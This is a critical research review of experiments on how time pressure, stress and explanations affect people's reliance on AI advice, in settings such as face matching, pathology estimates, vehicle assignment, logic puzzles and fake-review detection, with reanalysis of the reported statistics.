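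Unsure people were the most easily misled. On pairs where the aid was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess gave up a correct answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been "definitely" sure. Deferring when unsure is sensible with an aid this accurate, but it gives people little protection on hard cases where both they and the aid are likely to be wrong.

This was the researchers' second attempt. Their earlier preregistered experiment used a different set of faces, and its results pointed in the expected direction but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues suspect that those faces were too easy, since participants did unexpectedly well without the aid. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits Tunstall and Rice's finding that time pressure brings less benefit on easy searches. Even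 so, only one of the two experiments produced a clear result.

Participants who doubted the advice couldn't look at the faces again, although a passport officer could. But they had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to be swayed by it than an officer would be. People with no time limit typically take five or six seconds to compare a pair of faces, so the ten-second condition put participants under little time pressure.

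### Stress, responsibility and poor advice

A person under a deadline is likely to feel stressed as well as short of time. McGuire and Bernkopf tested stress on its own. They recruited 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all serving in the military, and put some through a standard procedure that raises stress by taking away control and making people feel judged. The stressed group showed higher levels of the hormone cortisol and more anxiety.

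Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence, saw an AI partner's prediction and gave a final answer. They worked with two partners, one 90% accurate and one 60% accurate, but were told that both were about 90% accurate. Participants relied more on the better partner. Stress had no significant overall effect on how often they deferred to a partner who disagreed with them. Among men who didn't know that correct answers earned money, stressed participants relied less on the better partner. The pandemic kept McGuire and Bernkopf from reaching their planned sample size, so a modest overall effect remains possible. Still, the result suggests that any extra reliance under time pressure may come from the shortage of time itself rather than from stress.

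McGuire and Bernkopf found that people took longer to overrule an AI partner than to go along with it. A deadline that cuts off the slowest decisions might therefore remove more refusals than acceptances, even if nobody's attitude to the advice changes. The researchers did not test this because they set no short deadline.

*Under Pressure*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, compared advice from AI with advice from human experts. With enough time, people tended to disagree with low-quality AI advice. Time pressure weakened that tendency, but it did not make people rely more on high-quality AI advice. Time pressure significantly increased agreement with human experts only when their advice was highly accurate. If this result holds up, time pressure can make people less wary of bad AI advice without bringing the benefit that Rice and Keller found with a good aid.

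Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to launch an attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds. In some scenarios, an AI system advised them after they had reviewed the details. In the moral scenarios, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

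Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60.3% of the moral scenarios. The type of scenario is the only influence on the attack rate that the researchers report, although they had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI system and so change their decisions.

However, the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance. If the system recommends attacking in half of the scenarios, someone who always follows its advice will attack in 50% of them, and so will someone who ignores it and tosses a coin. Only a comparison between scenarios with different advice would show whether participants followed it.

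Participants felt less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 70.8 with four seconds and 73.3 with fifteen. The average was 69.1 with the AI system and 75.2 without it. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that pressure may lead to over-reliance. But someone who has had four seconds to decide whether to kill people could reasonably feel less responsible whether or not they relied on the AI system.

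Some sources report much larger effects. Chierici (2025), in the newsletter article *The Perils of Automation Bias*, cites a 2024 study by Dudek and Schulte on time-sensitive decisions and says that people follow AI into errors 30 to 90% of the time. Such a rate can't show the effect of time pressure without a comparable rate for people who had longer to decide.

### Doing worse than the aid alone

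Rieger and Manzey's participants mostly did worse than their aids, and Hua and colleagues' participants were right about 79% of the time with an aid that was right 92.3% of the time. Hua and colleagues describe similar results from other face-matching experiments, luggage screening and medical search tasks. In one face-matching experiment, the system was right every time, but people using it still made mistakes.

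It is hard to avoid this result when the aid is much more accurate than the person. The person must overrule the aid when it is wrong, and the gains from doing so must exceed the losses from overruling it when it is right. Let *A* be the share of cases in which only the aid is right, and *B* the share in which only the person is right. As before, *H* is the share of right advice that the person accepts after disagreeing, and *W* is the share of wrong advice. The person and the aid together beat the aid alone only if

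$$(1-W)\,B > (1-H)\,A$$

Hua's participants were right 65.3% of the time without the aid. If their mistakes were independent of the aid's, only the aid would be right in about 32% of cases and only the person in about 5%. To be more accurate than the aid alone, even someone who rejected all its wrong advice would have to accept more than 84% of the right advice they disagreed with, and most people can't tell good advice from bad nearly that well.

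Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and algorithmic judgements did better than using either source alone. The human judgements must therefore contain some useful information, which people fail to use well when they decide for themselves whether to accept the advice. Time pressure could bring people closer to the aid's accuracy by making them defer more often, but deferring would discard that information.

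These experiments alone don't show that human operators are a waste of money. The researchers fix the aid's accuracy in advance, and most participants are students or online volunteers. A system at a real border may have to process faces or documents of a kind its makers never tested. But an organisation that keeps an operator for this reason needs to measure how many of the system's mistakes that operator catches.

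### Which experiments found more reliance or more harm

Reliance and harm did not rise together in most of these experiments:

| Experiment | More reliance under time pressure? | Worse performance with the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Keller, very reliable aid | Yes | No, better |
| Rice and colleagues, drone task | Yes | Only with a less reliable aid |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Yes, more requests for a plan | No significant change |
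| Rieger and Manzey, luggage, advice first | Unclear | Yes |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage, advice afterwards | Unclear | No |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage with a moving window | No sign of it | Yes |
| Rieger and Manzey, visual search | Probably, since people searched less | No |
| Hua and colleagues | More switches, mostly from more disagreements | No significant rise in harm from wrong advice |
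| Salatino and colleagues | No effect reported on decisions | No effect reported on decisions |

Rice's experiments show the clearest increases in reliance and, according to Rieger and colleagues, used much stronger time pressure than theirs. In the luggage tasks, people lost accuracy under the shorter deadline with the moving window and, in the earlier study, when advice came first. Both losses occurred with or without the aid, so they don't show that extra reliance caused the harm. Only the drone task links greater reliance under time pressure with worse performance, and only when the aid was less reliable.

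## Pathologists estimating tumour content against the clock

Pathologists often have to judge by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. A genetic test of the tumour is reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA, and for direct DNA sequencing the minimum is 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly judges a sample to be above that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would be more accurate, but it takes too long for routine work.

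Rosbach and colleagues used this task to study how experts use AI advice under time pressure. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician who works with pathology samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. Most of the experiments described so far relied on students, novices or online volunteers, so this one is a better guide to what trained professionals do.

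### Twenty images, seen twice

Participants first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or colorectal tissue without help. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with AI advice. In each session, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) gave participants a ten-second countdown for each image. They used a standard model of how quickly people operate a computer to estimate that entering an answer would take at least seven seconds. Pilot participants found seven seconds too short, so the researchers used the fastest pilot participant's average time per image instead. When three-quarters of the countdown had passed, the software blurred the image and any AI advice, but participants could still answer after the time ran out.

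The experiment therefore combined a visible timer with a brief display. A pathologist still undecided after 7.5 seconds could take longer, but had to work from memory. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from a queue of specimens rather than a countdown for each one.

The advice, including its errors, came from a working AI system. The researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used. It was accurate on about half of the images but made sizeable errors on others. Its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234.

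Every piece of advice came with an explanation that showed one tumour cell and one other cell as examples of what the system looked for. The system had classified these two cells with the most confidence, so they were unlikely to expose a mistake. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked how the system had classified the cells. The dots could have exposed a mistake, but participants had to switch them on and study them within 7.5 seconds. Because the researchers never showed the advice without the explanation, we can't tell whether the explanation made any difference.

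### One experiment in several papers

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported the negative consultations in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. The 2026 paper, *Stuck on Suggestions*, describes itself as an extension of that paper. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* covers cases where the expert and the AI system made similar mistakes. Its participant table matches the 2026 paper's exactly on age, gender and experience, and both papers report that 31 people started and 28 finished.

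These papers all analyse the same 28 people, so their agreement that reliance rose under time pressure should count as the result of one experiment, not as a replication. *Cognitive biases in AI-assisted medical decision making* (2026), from the same group, is a literature review.

### Accuracy with and without the countdown

The researchers measured error as the distance between an estimate and the true percentage. The averages, in percentage points, were:

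| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI advice | 11.74 | 12.23 |

Estimates were significantly more accurate with AI advice (p < 0.01). Time pressure had no significant overall effect on error (p = 0.19), and its interaction with AI was not significant either (p = 0.46). Judging by the averages, the countdown may have reduced accuracy less when participants had advice, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

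Rosbach and colleagues found a significant effect of time pressure when they analysed the unaided session separately (p = 0.045), but they tested only for an increase in error. A test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.09.

The lack of a significant overall effect is also only weak evidence that the countdown was harmless. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the main analysis treated the 112 averages, four from each pathologist, as if they came from 112 different people. Comparing each pathologist with themselves would normally make a small effect easier to detect.

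The aided session always came second, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The two weeks between sessions were long enough to forget many details of an image, but by the second session participants were more familiar with the task and the software. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, found a larger improvement among 69 pathologists who assessed ten images and then reassessed them with an AI overlay. The typical spread of their estimates around the truth fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. The aided assessment came second here too, and the researchers mention no deadline. Together, the two experiments make it likely that AI advice helps with this task, but neither shows exactly how much.

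### How often wrong advice overturned a right answer

Time pressure could make automation bias more frequent, more severe or both. *Frequency* is how often people adopt a wrong answer because of the aid, and *severity* is how large the resulting error is. Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations by treating an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the true value.

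Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, correct advice led a participant to fix a wrong first answer. Switching to the AI system's side of the threshold for sequencing therefore hurt slightly more often than it helped, although a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

This is compatible with the fall in average error. If the true value is 55%, changing an estimate from 70% to 60% cuts the error by ten points but leaves the estimate on the same side of the threshold. If the true value is 28%, changing an estimate from 27% to 23% adds only four points of error but moves the estimate to the wrong side of the threshold.

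Nineteen cases occurred in each condition, but these numbers are too small to show that time pressure has no effect on frequency. Even if all the estimates are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the true rate could have risen from 7% to nearly 11% under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues accept that they may have had too few cases to detect a change.

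The 7% figure is a share of all aided estimates, so the rate among cases where wrong advice could have misled someone must have been higher. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) wrongly describes it as the share of initially correct answers that pathologists abandoned after wrong advice. Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that makes AI software for pathology.

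But some of the 38 changes might have happened without advice, as with the endoscopists who diagnosed the same clips twice. No group assessed the images twice without AI, so we don't know how many.

### Whether time pressure made the errors larger

In the negative consultations, final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to worsen automation bias, and Casu repeats this as one of the experiment's main lessons.

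The claim rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. They considered the sample unsuitable for their usual tests and reported only descriptive figures. But they did publish the standard deviations, 17.37 and 20.71, which allow a rough check:

$$t = \frac{27.79 - 19.42}{\sqrt{\dfrac{17.37^2}{19} + \dfrac{20.71^2}{19}}} \approx 1.35$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points smaller under time pressure to 21 points larger. Even this calculation probably overstates how certain the result is, because it treats the 38 cases as independent although some must come from the same people or images. The anonymised data are public, so someone could do a better analysis that accounts for repeated people and images.

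The final error can also include error that was there before the advice, so the increase in error from the first estimate to the final one would be a better measure of severity. Suppose the true value is 60%, a pathologist first estimates 30%, and the AI system estimates 15%. If the pathologist settles on 24%, the final error is 36 points, but 30 of those were there before the advice.

The size of an error also depends on the image. A pathologist who wrongly settles on 20% is off by 10 percentage points if the true figure is 30%, but by 50 if it is 70%. The negative consultations were not guaranteed to involve the same images in both conditions, so a few more extreme images in one condition could account for the gap.

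The researchers link the larger errors to greater reliance on the advice under time pressure. That is plausible, because someone who moves further towards a wrong number will usually end up further from the truth. But the reliance figures in *Stuck on Suggestions* cover all aided estimates, so they can't show that reliance also rose in these 38 cases.

### Reliance and anchoring

The better evidence that time pressure changed behaviour is that average reliance across all aided estimates, measured by the normalised weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 for the increase.

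However, this measure also counts random changes as reliance. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, and is then shown the AI system's estimate of 60%. If the pathologist ignores the advice but happens to say 30% the second time, the score is 0.25. If haste makes the second estimate more variable and the pathologist says 20%, the score is 0.33. The advice had no influence in either case, so some of the increase under the countdown could be noise.

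Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which predicted each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI system's advice while allowing for differences between participants. Overall, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the advice 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. They interpret the weight on the advice as *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information seen early on, and conclude that time pressure strengthened it. They did not test whether the rise from 0.41 to 0.48 was statistically significant.

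"Anchoring" may be the wrong word, because in the classic experiments an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates, whereas an AI system's estimate is usually informative. Collins raises this question about similar research in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* A weight of 0.44 is also close to the 0.5 that makes sense when combining two equally good, independent estimates.

The model also has trouble separating the influence of the advice from that of the image. If a pathologist ignores the AI system and estimates each image twice, both estimates will tend to be higher when the true value is higher, and so will the AI system's. In the model, the AI system's number will therefore help to predict the second estimate despite having had no influence on it.

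A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the errors of the pathologist and the AI system are independent, each with a standard deviation of 15. The model would give both the first estimate and the ignored advice a weight of 0.42. If a countdown raises the standard deviation of the pathologist's errors to 17, the weight on the first estimate falls to 0.36 and that on the advice rises to 0.47. This looks much like what Rosbach and colleagues found.

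Real pathologists probably repeat some of their own errors, which would increase the weight on the first estimate, and these participants are unlikely to have ignored the advice altogether. But the example shows that the weights don't directly measure the AI system's influence.

The same problem affects another analysis, in which the advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers interpret the 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. They may be right, but showing this would require a group that assessed the images twice without AI.

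### When the expert and the AI system were both wrong

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examines cases in which the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They concluded that time pressure weakened the bias instead.

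The evidence is a coefficient that relates the final estimate's distance from the advice to the first estimate's distance from it. The coefficient was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, which means that participants kept about 65% of their original distance when they had time and 56% when they were hurried. But this drop would also occur if hurried people simply moved further towards all advice, whether or not it resembled their own answer.

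The researchers recognised that a fixed weight on the advice could produce such a coefficient, so they ran a second analysis. It compared advice close to the participant's first estimate with advice further away, but did not compare the two time conditions. The apparent drop in confirmation bias may therefore be the rise in reliance measured in another way.

### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied less on the advice. In a second mixed-effects model, normalised reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-point scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the result depends mainly on the difference between the eight with five to ten years and the 15 with more than 15. The modelled gap between those two groups is 0.12, twice the average change associated with the countdown.

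Lower reliance isn't necessarily better judgement, because the model doesn't separate good advice from bad. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may reject advice that would have helped them. The model also leaves out time pressure, so it can't show whether experience protects people when they are hurried.

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate. Reliance was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided session (p = 0.050), but 0.08 higher for each extra point in the aided session. The first result suggests that people who trust their own judgement take less advice, although the evidence is borderline.

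Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI system leads people to follow it more. But participants gave their ratings after deciding, so following the system could instead have made them feel reassured. A pathologist who has just moved their estimate close to the AI system's may feel confident because the two now agree.

The researchers also suggest that time pressure increases reliance by making people less sure of themselves. The ratings give this little support, since average confidence in the aided session was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

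## Experiments that combine explanations with a deadline

Rosbach and colleagues did not compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one, so they could not test whether explanations helped their pathologists. Many researchers have made this comparison, but usually without a deadline. Only a few experiments also vary the time available.

### Explanations without a deadline

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. They hoped explanations would reduce the errors people make by relying too much on an aid, but explanations did not reduce these errors and sometimes increased them. People with explanations did finish sooner and were often more accurate, and they did not find the work more demanding.

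Because an aid is usually right, people can become more accurate overall by following its right advice more often, even if they don't catch more of its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People correctly overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an aid were right in 80 of 100 cases, these figures would mean about four more right answers when it was right and half a right answer fewer when it was wrong, so overall accuracy would rise by about three points.

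Explanations saved time in Vered's experiments, but not all explanations do. They can't save time for someone who would have accepted the recommendation at a glance. *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens, found that people took 4.6 seconds longer to choose a recommendation with an unstructured explanation and 1.9 seconds longer with a structured one.

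Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

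None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Participants followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase in reliance with explanations seemed to come from cases in which the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed participants down. Marusich and colleagues started timing responses only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so their response times leave out much of the reading time, which would count under a fixed deadline.

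An experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, found a similar pattern in real work. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a health competition. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale. On subjective criteria, screeners followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

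This may be because a screener can check a factual claim against the entry but has nothing to check an opinion against. Lane and colleagues also found that screeners who clicked more on the AI material were more likely to override a recommendation to reject an entry on objective grounds. However, the researchers did not control how much screeners clicked, and a screener who already doubts a recommendation may click more to find out what is wrong.

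A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), compares the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners did better with AI than without it, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations, even though they followed the AI's advice more often. The paper also gives some evidence that rationales may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

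Explanations have sometimes helped people resist wrong advice, as in Vasconcelos's mazes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7% of manipulated cases with ordinary AI advice, but in 20.0% when they also saw heatmaps of the image. Among the most experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 30.0% to about one in six. The heatmaps seem to have been added in a later phase, so some of the improvement may be due to what the radiologists had already learned about the AI's mistakes. Still, a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of a scan can reveal an error quickly, while a plausible written explanation is less likely to do so.

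Reviews of this research reach mixed conclusions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in medical emergencies, cites experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust if they are too technical, too demanding or even too simple, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They think getting people to put more effort into verification is a more promising remedy. This is difficult under a deadline, which limits how much effort people can make. Their review excluded conference papers, so it left out the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues.

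### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft came closest to a direct test in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants accepted or rejected an aid's advice on which uninhabited vehicles to assign to missions. They made each decision after either 12 or 25 seconds, and the display gave them either more or less information about the aid's reasoning.

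Participants used the advice less accurately with a 12-second deadline than with a 25-second one, and felt their workload was higher. When the aid was more transparent, they used its advice more accurately, trusted it more and found it more usable, but this did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the task. On each mission, participants choose between two vehicles that differ in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The importance of these qualities changes from mission to mission. Symbols on a map show conditions such as rain, which can make a vehicle slower or easier to discover. An aid called the Recommender takes all of this into account and recommends one vehicle, and its advice is correct on 80% of missions.

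With low transparency, participants see only how much weight the Recommender gives each quality. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rates better on each quality and bar graphs showing how it calculated the scores. If the Recommender hasn't accounted for rain, the rain symbol is missing from the graph. An attentive participant can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but this takes time. On some missions the Recommender makes a small error and still picks the right vehicle, so a mistake in the graph doesn't always mean the advice is wrong.

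### Helping under pressure and cancelling its cost

It would be easy to take Tatasciore and Loft's result to mean that transparency stopped working at 12 seconds. But an explanation can help hurried people without making them any less vulnerable to the deadline. Invented accuracy figures show the difference:

| Effect of transparency | Less transparency, 25 seconds | More transparency, 25 seconds | Less transparency, 12 seconds | More transparency, 12 seconds |
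|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps equally at both deadlines | 80% | 86% | 72% | 78% |
| Stops helping at 12 seconds | 80% | 86% | 72% | 72% |
| Cancels the cost of the deadline | 80% | 86% | 72% | 86% |

If transparency helps equally at both deadlines, it adds six points at each, and the shorter deadline subtracts eight points with either display. An operator who has only 12 seconds still does better with the more transparent display. If transparency removes the effect of the shorter deadline, its benefit grows from six points at the longer deadline to 14 at the shorter one.

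Tatasciore and Loft's conclusion is evidence against the last of these patterns. To show that transparency had stopped helping, they would have needed to find similar results with the two displays at 12 seconds. An overall benefit doesn't show whether transparency helped at 12 seconds, because it would appear even if transparency helped only at 25 seconds. In the second row of the table, the benefit still averages three points over the two deadlines.

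A manager may instead want to know what would happen if an organisation improved its explanations and cut the time per case from 25 seconds to 12. If the better explanations added six percentage points at both deadlines, accuracy would fall from 80% to 78%, but with a ten-point benefit it would rise to 82%. Better explanations could therefore more than make up for a shorter deadline even if they helped hurried people no more than others. Accuracy would be higher still if the organisation kept the longer deadline.

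An experiment estimates the average benefit of transparency more precisely than the effect of a deadline on that benefit. It can therefore show clearly that transparency helps but leave considerable doubt about whether it helps more, less or equally under a short deadline.

Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can influence how people process transparent information. That is plausible, but a fall in accuracy with the more transparent display doesn't prove it, because people with 12 seconds also have less time to study the map. They would probably make more mistakes even if they took in everything on the graphs.

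### Better accuracy without more errors caught

Organisations that employ operators to catch mistakes also need to know whether the extra accuracy came from accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of six of their vehicle management experiments, apparently including the one with two deadlines. High transparency led people to accept more right advice and helped them distinguish right advice from wrong overall. It did not lead them to reject wrong advice significantly more often, and it made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender. It also helped them make correct decisions faster and made the work feel easier.

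In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, high transparency improved every outcome the researchers measured, including speed and workload, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in the two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025. They combined the results of the individual experiments partly because of this inconsistency. They included the nonsignificant results, which makes the overall estimate more credible.

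Another experiment with a similar task measured verification directly. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Greater transparency made them use the calculator less and did not make their decisions more accurate. Some participants may have found the display informative enough to do without the calculator. Similarly, hospital staff in the scheduling study spent less time on the schedule when they had explanations to read.

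In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although people without recommendations seemed to examine it more closely. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. The results suggest that people may find this kind of information more useful for confirming an answer than for reaching one. That would explain why transparency helps people accept right advice more than it helps them reject wrong advice.

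Transparency may also help some people more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that it improved accuracy only for participants who were better at controlling their attention. A deadline could make transparency less useful if hurrying reduces that control, but this is only a guess. Tatasciore and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which transparency also did not offset the harm when participants had another task to do at the same time.

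### Logic puzzles with a timer

Swaroop and colleagues compared different ways of giving AI assistance in puzzles where people prescribed medicines to aliens. Some participants had no AI help, some saw the AI system's advice before answering, some gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and some had a random mixture of the three. The advice always came with an explanation, which named a symptom that followed from the alien's rules and led to the recommended medicine.

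The first experiment switched the timer on and off. When advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, which was not a significant difference. Participants tended to stay fast after the timer was gone, so Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment with 316 new people. Each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. One timer counted down the 20 minutes, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds for each patient, plus 20 seconds for reconsidering when advice came after the participant's initial answer.

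Participants in this experiment scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for one that worked but was not the best, and 0 for a wrong one. Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that they accepted.

| Assistance | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per patient, no timer | Seconds per patient, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
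| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Judgement first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The timer raised overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.008) in the group that received advice first. This group also worked faster and accepted more of the faulty advice than the other two assisted groups when the timer was on. The three assisted groups had similar scores, with or without the timer.

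An 18-point rise in overreliance is consistent with a fall of only 0.03 in the score, because most of the AI system's advice was correct. It gave the best answer 60% of the time, a second-best answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time, so the rise affects only about 7% of patients. If the rise was the same for both kinds of faulty advice, it would lower the score by at most about 0.05, and by less if some people would have made a mistake anyway.

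Some hurried participants would probably have made the same mistakes without the AI system. Each alien had two medicines that worked, and a hurried participant might stop after finding the first one. If the AI system had recommended the same medicine, the mistake would count as overreliance. The unassisted group's score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under time pressure, which shows that hurried people made more mistakes of their own. But Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often unassisted people chose the medicines that the AI system would have wrongly recommended, so we can't subtract those mistakes from the 18 points.

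The explanation may have done little to help participants recognize second-best advice. They could use it to check quickly that a medicine worked, but to find out whether another was better, they had to go through the rest of the rules. This weakness is common in explanations. A doctor who reads a good reason for prescribing one drug still has to think of the alternatives.

Under time pressure, people who judged first accepted faulty advice less often than those who didn't (44% against 59%). The results are often taken as support for having hurried people judge first, but they don't show that doing so protects people from the effect of the timer. The timer raised overreliance by eight points in the group that judged first and by 18 points in the other, and the published standard errors imply that this difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24).

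Judging first also took longer, at 55 seconds per patient instead of 41. At these average speeds and scores, someone who saw advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with the timer, but would accept about seven faulty recommendations. Someone who judged first would earn about 17 points and accept about four. An organisation that values output might therefore prefer to show advice first, while one that worries about serious mistakes might prefer to have people judge first.

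The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it is applied. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time for that first judgment did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. People who have already answered can keep their answer when time runs out, but if they see the advice first, accepting it is likely to be the quickest response.

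In the second experiment, assistance seems to have offset much of the drop in scores caused by the timer. People who saw advice first outscored people working alone by 0.11 without the timer and by 0.23 with it. This increase of 0.12 is suggestive but not conclusive, because its 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly −0.02 to 0.26. The first experiment shows no such increase, as people working alone scored about the same with the timer as without it.

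This doesn't contradict Tatasciore and Loft, who gave all their participants advice and compared two displays. Swaroop and colleagues compared people with and without any assistance. Advice alone can protect accuracy when people are rushed, as it did in Rieger and Manzey's visual search study. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test advice without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed. Participants might have done just as well if they had seen only the name of a medicine.

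### Hotel reviews, bonuses and penalties

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online participants whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI system's answer and then made a final decision. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw the review with words highlighted by LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the AI system's answer. A third group read an explanation from ChatGPT.

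Everyone judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules:

- In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents.
- In the payment condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents and each wrong one cost 80 cents.
- In the timed condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

Participants could continue after the 30 seconds, but they lost the bonus if they did. They took an average of 30 seconds per review in the other conditions and only 20 in the timed one, so they hurried more than they needed to. At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, people read about 80 words in 20 seconds. The reviews were 45 to 120 words long, and ChatGPT was instructed to explain the answer in fewer than 50 words, so many participants can't have read both the review and the explanation carefully.

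Haduong and Smith used the two relative measures of reliance, one for adopting right advice and one for keeping right answers. They report that ChatGPT's explanations improved both measures under the baseline rule. In the timed condition, both fell significantly for people who had these explanations (p = 0.028 and p = 0.009 after correction for multiple tests). They conclude that pressure cancelled the benefit of the explanations.

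They attribute the losses to people relying more on the AI system under time pressure. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Greater reliance would explain why participants gave up more of their own right answers when the system was wrong, but not why they adopted less of its advice when it was right. They became worse at telling right advice from wrong, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity.

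The explanations could have caused such a loss. ChatGPT wrote them after being told whether to call the review genuine or fake, and could have argued for either answer. A person with enough time may notice that an argument is generic or doesn't fit the review, while someone who skims it can tell only that it sounds reasonable. The researchers did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations, though.

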